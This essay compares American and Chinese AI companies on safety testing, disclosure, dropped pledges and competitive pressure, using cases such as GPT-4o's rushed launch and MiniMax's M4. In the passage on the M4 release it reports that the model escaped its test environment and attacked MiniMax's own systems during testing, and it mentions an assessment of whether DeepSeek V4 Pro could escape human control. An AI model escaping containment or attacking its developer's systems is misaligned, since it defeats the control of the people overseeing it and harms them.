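A widely repeated statistic suggests that Chinese companies have been careless. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), model-specific safety results had been published for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and for only nine by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

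The figure does not compare China with the United States, because SemiAnalysis counted no American models. It also averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor versions that posed little danger. And a company can test a model without publishing the results. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. But it leaves the models' names out of most of the results it reports, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. State officials may therefore know which models are dangerous when customers don't.

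The leading American companies usually publish a long safety report, often called a system card, with each major model, but some reports come late. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report about six weeks later. The companies also control much of what the reports contain. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI has the final say over which of its outside testers' findings go into its system cards. In one case in the same survey, outside tests finished only after the developer's own staff had begun using the model widely.

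The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also grades companies. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). American companies received both the highest grade and a failing one, although they all operate under the same national government and face the same foreign rival, so differences between managers must explain a good deal of the variation.

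Regulation still seems to matter for some practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some measures than Western companies had.

### A pledge dropped and safeguards added

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, even if that meant pausing alone. It dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, according to *Time*, Anthropic promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

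That is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since a competitor with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind and one in a close race can't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called for companies to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". Anthropic gave up a limit on its own research because of competitors, but in the same month it resisted Pentagon pressure to give up its limits on military use, at a cost it put at billions of dollars.

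Chinese companies moved in the opposite direction late in the year. Thorbecke describes most of these changes, and Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, adds DeepSeek's new policy:

| Company | Change |
|---|---|
| Tencent | An 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company |
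| DeepSeek | An outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, then a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control |
| Moonshot | Weaker hacking abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Security reviews of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | New guardrails for its flagship model, with the more powerful version kept closed |

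Companies give up little by taking some of these steps. Keeping a model closed also lets Alibaba charge for access to it. Moonshot gave up more, because it made its model worse at a skill that some customers would pay for.

Several pressures could explain the Chinese changes. Models had become more dangerous, and Beijing had published its third safety framework in September. Officials had also been building a benchmark to test models for problems such as data leaks, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Foreign examples probably contributed too, through learning rather than race pressure. Visitors to Chinese laboratories met a researcher who took some safety cues from METR, an American testing organisation, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*.

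### Competitors at home and abroad

Structural realism starts from the absence of a world government, but OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all operate under national governments. Congress could require every American developer to test its models for 60 days, and none would fall behind another American developer by complying. When companies in one country cut their tests to beat one another, the lack of a common rule reflects that country's politics. The missing rule is evidence for structural realism only if the government refuses to set it because it fears a foreign rival.

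The timing of a launch can help show which competitor mattered. In a hypothetical case, a developer is considering four more weeks of tests. Its nearest domestic competitor will release a similar model in two weeks, and its nearest foreign competitor is 26 weeks behind. Running the tests would let the domestic competitor release first, but would shorten the developer's lead over the foreign one by only about 15%. If the developer skips the tests, domestic competition is the more likely reason.

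| What hurried the company | Example | Whether it supports structural realism |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor in the same country | Alibaba's holiday release after R1, 2025 | No |
| A competitor abroad | Altman's promise to "pull up some releases" after R1, 2025 | Weakly, since companies in friendly countries also compete |
| A government that fears another state | Washington rejecting a common delay because of China | Yes, if the fear is the real reason |

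Anthropic's reasons involve more than one source of pressure. When it dropped its pledge in February, its closest competitors were American. According to Ma, Amodei said in December that the American industry should not pause unless China was part of a global pause. An American law could remove the pressure from American competitors but not the pressure from China.

### Two releases

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In August it published a safety report that placed the model's persuasive ability just inside the medium-risk band,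 a level at which its policy allowed release.

OpenAI was trying to get ahead of Google, another Californian company. No government had asked OpenAI to hurry, and no law required a longer test. The decision is therefore some evidence of how much risk OpenAI would accept to beat a domestic competitor, but it shows very little about the effect of international rivalry.

MiniMax's release of its M4 model in late 2026 was more cautious. Ma reports that during tests and training the model broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and found many serious flaws in widely used software. It also combined weaknesses to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a few Chinese research institutions that met its requirements.

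ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had suggested that a Chinese company with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos might publish it as usual, give other companies access first, or keep it hidden inside laboratories and ministries. MiniMax chose a mix of these, with a weakened version for the public and the dangerous abilities reserved for selected domestic users.

Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, told *Global Times* that the tighter rules were "self-initiated". Outsiders can't easily check this, because officials could have given instructions in private. The restriction to Chinese institutions suggests that national advantage mattered as well as safety, since a government would value a tool that breaks other people's codes. Whatever its reasons, MiniMax limited who could use the model's abilities but did not stop developing them.

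### Who can slow a company down

American employees can slow a company by leaving or speaking out, and Thorbecke notes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. But employees have also removed a check on a company's leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of neglecting safety, and many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's success.

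Shareholders usually have the same interest in growth, though they could demand more care if they expected an accident to destroy their investment. Courts can only partly protect a company that refuses a government's demand. Judge Lin's order left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Such a ruling also doesn't affect the race between companies, which only a common rule from Congress or the states could slow.

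An elected government can sometimes stop a product as fast as a party-state can. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin.

Chinese courts have begun to set limits on companies. The Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, which requires a victim to show that the provider was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That could make companies test more thoroughly, but the courts work under the party's leadership and are unlikely to protect a company from the party.

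Chinese regulators and party bodies can slow competition between companies more easily than American institutions can, because they can give every developer the same order without waiting for a legislature. They can also punish a company that objects. In November 2020, they stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the month before, though the regulators also had real concerns about Ant's lending. Ant did not challenge them in court. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the Pentagon twice and in November 2026 completed the largest initial public offering on record. A Chinese developer that publicly refused a military use of its model as too dangerous would be much less likely to stay in business.
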